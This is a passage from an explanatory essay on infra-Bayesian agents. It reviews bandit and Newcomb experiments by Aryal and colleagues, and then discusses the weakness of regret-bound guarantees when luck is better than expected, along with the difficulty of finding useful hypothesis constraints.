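In the second, one arm gave a reward with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed it an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. Its ordinary regret could be as high as 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for a Bayesian agent that always pulled the first arm.

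But this Bayesian agent pulled the first arm because its prior put all the weight on one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that with a uniform prior it would have pulled the second. They also defend the infra-Bayesian agent for staying with the second arm even if the first keeps giving higher rewards, since the mechanism might be adversarial. This caution seems excessive over a long run, because Exp3 would also secure almost 0.4 per step and could benefit from the first arm's higher rewards.

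The third experiment used Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking only the opaque box earns 10q on average and taking both earns 11 − 10q, so taking one box is better when q is above 0.55. The agent switched to taking one box at this point, as it should. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested its decision-making but not its learning.

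The last experiment did involve learning. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. (This isn't a trap in the sense used earlier, because the agent can switch arms afterwards.) The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky, and judged each arm by the worse of the two cases. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability of either 99% or 1%:

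| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward. Thompson sampling with the wrong prior did about as badly, and catastrophes occurred in 64.5% of its runs.

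The infra-Bayesian agent thus did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to large losses. The figures imply runs of about 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. Always pulling the lower-reward arm then loses 40 in a safe world, while always pulling the higher-reward arm loses 960 on average in a risky one. Of these two policies, the cautious one is better only if more than 4% of worlds are risky.

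Aryal and colleagues point out that their agent handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and that its regret is still linear. The agent also has no state to track, so none of the experiments tests planning. In the last experiment, its hypotheses about safe and risky worlds covered every world. The results show what caution does when a prior is wrong, but they don't test whether the theory helps an agent whose hypotheses all leave something out, which is its main purpose.

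### When things go better than expected

The benchmark takes the worst case over everything a hypothesis leaves out, so the guarantee is weak when the actual case is much better. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 per step for keeping its hand off a hot stove, and nothing if it touches the stove. The rest of the world adds between 0 and 0.8 per step, and the agent has no hypothesis about that part. The benchmark is 0.2. If the rest of the world adds 0.5 on average, an agent that touches the stove at every step earns 0.5. Its regret is negative, so a regret bound can't rule this behaviour out.

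*Performance guarantees* illustrates this with an agent that knows the stove burns it and believes an evil deity controls everything else. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, none of its hypotheses can explain such good luck, so it no longer has a reason to avoid touching the stove.

The problem is smaller if some true hypothesis accounts for most of the luck. For example, if a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.45 from the rest of the world, the benchmark rises to 0.65. The agent could earn 0.7 by never touching the stove, so it can now touch it on at most a quarter of its steps without falling below the benchmark.

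One proposed repair is to add hypotheses which say that the stove burns and that everything else is, on average, at least as good as some stated level. But it is hard to choose the period to average over. If the period is fixed, say 100 steps, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate every useful hypothesis of this kind. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to depend on the discount factor, and such hypotheses can make a class unlearnable. For example, suppose a hypothesis says that the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove.

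A commenter on the post replied that the agent touches the stove to explore, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish when they ran the experiments that led to fertilisers and medicines. The post's author answered that the agent has already learned that the stove burns, and that it seems strange for a change in the weather to undo what it learned.

In the discussion, one reply was that an algorithm resembling upper confidence bounds would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile, even though the regret bound alone doesn't require this. This seems to be the best reply, because it suggests that the weakness may lie in what the bound measures rather than in how a sensible agent would behave, but it isn't a theorem. Another proposal was a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal when the environment is slightly noisy.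 It was later withdrawn because two true hypotheses may not share an optimal policy.

### Finding useful constraints

The other main objection is that nobody knows which constraints to give the agent. They must be simple enough for an agent much smaller than its world, but detailed enough that the worst case isn't hopeless. *Performance guarantees* calls finding such a class the natural next step, but doubts that theory alone can do it. The prior over constraints matters too, because an agent can still fall for a series of false promises, like the agent that idled while waiting for a green light, if its prior favours hypotheses in which the promises are true.

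The commenter thought it natural to assume that a rich and manageable prior exists. A simplicity-weighted prior over programs with limited running time would almost work, and the main obstacle is the amount of computation it requires. Deep learning also shows that simple algorithms can do well in many fields, which suggests some mathematical reason for their success.

That is reasonable evidence that our world has patterns a small agent can learn. It is weaker evidence for useful constraints, because a network can predict well on average without bounding how bad the outcome could be. A robot might correctly predict that people usually step out of its way, but a guarantee would need a true hypothesis about what people do the rest of the time.
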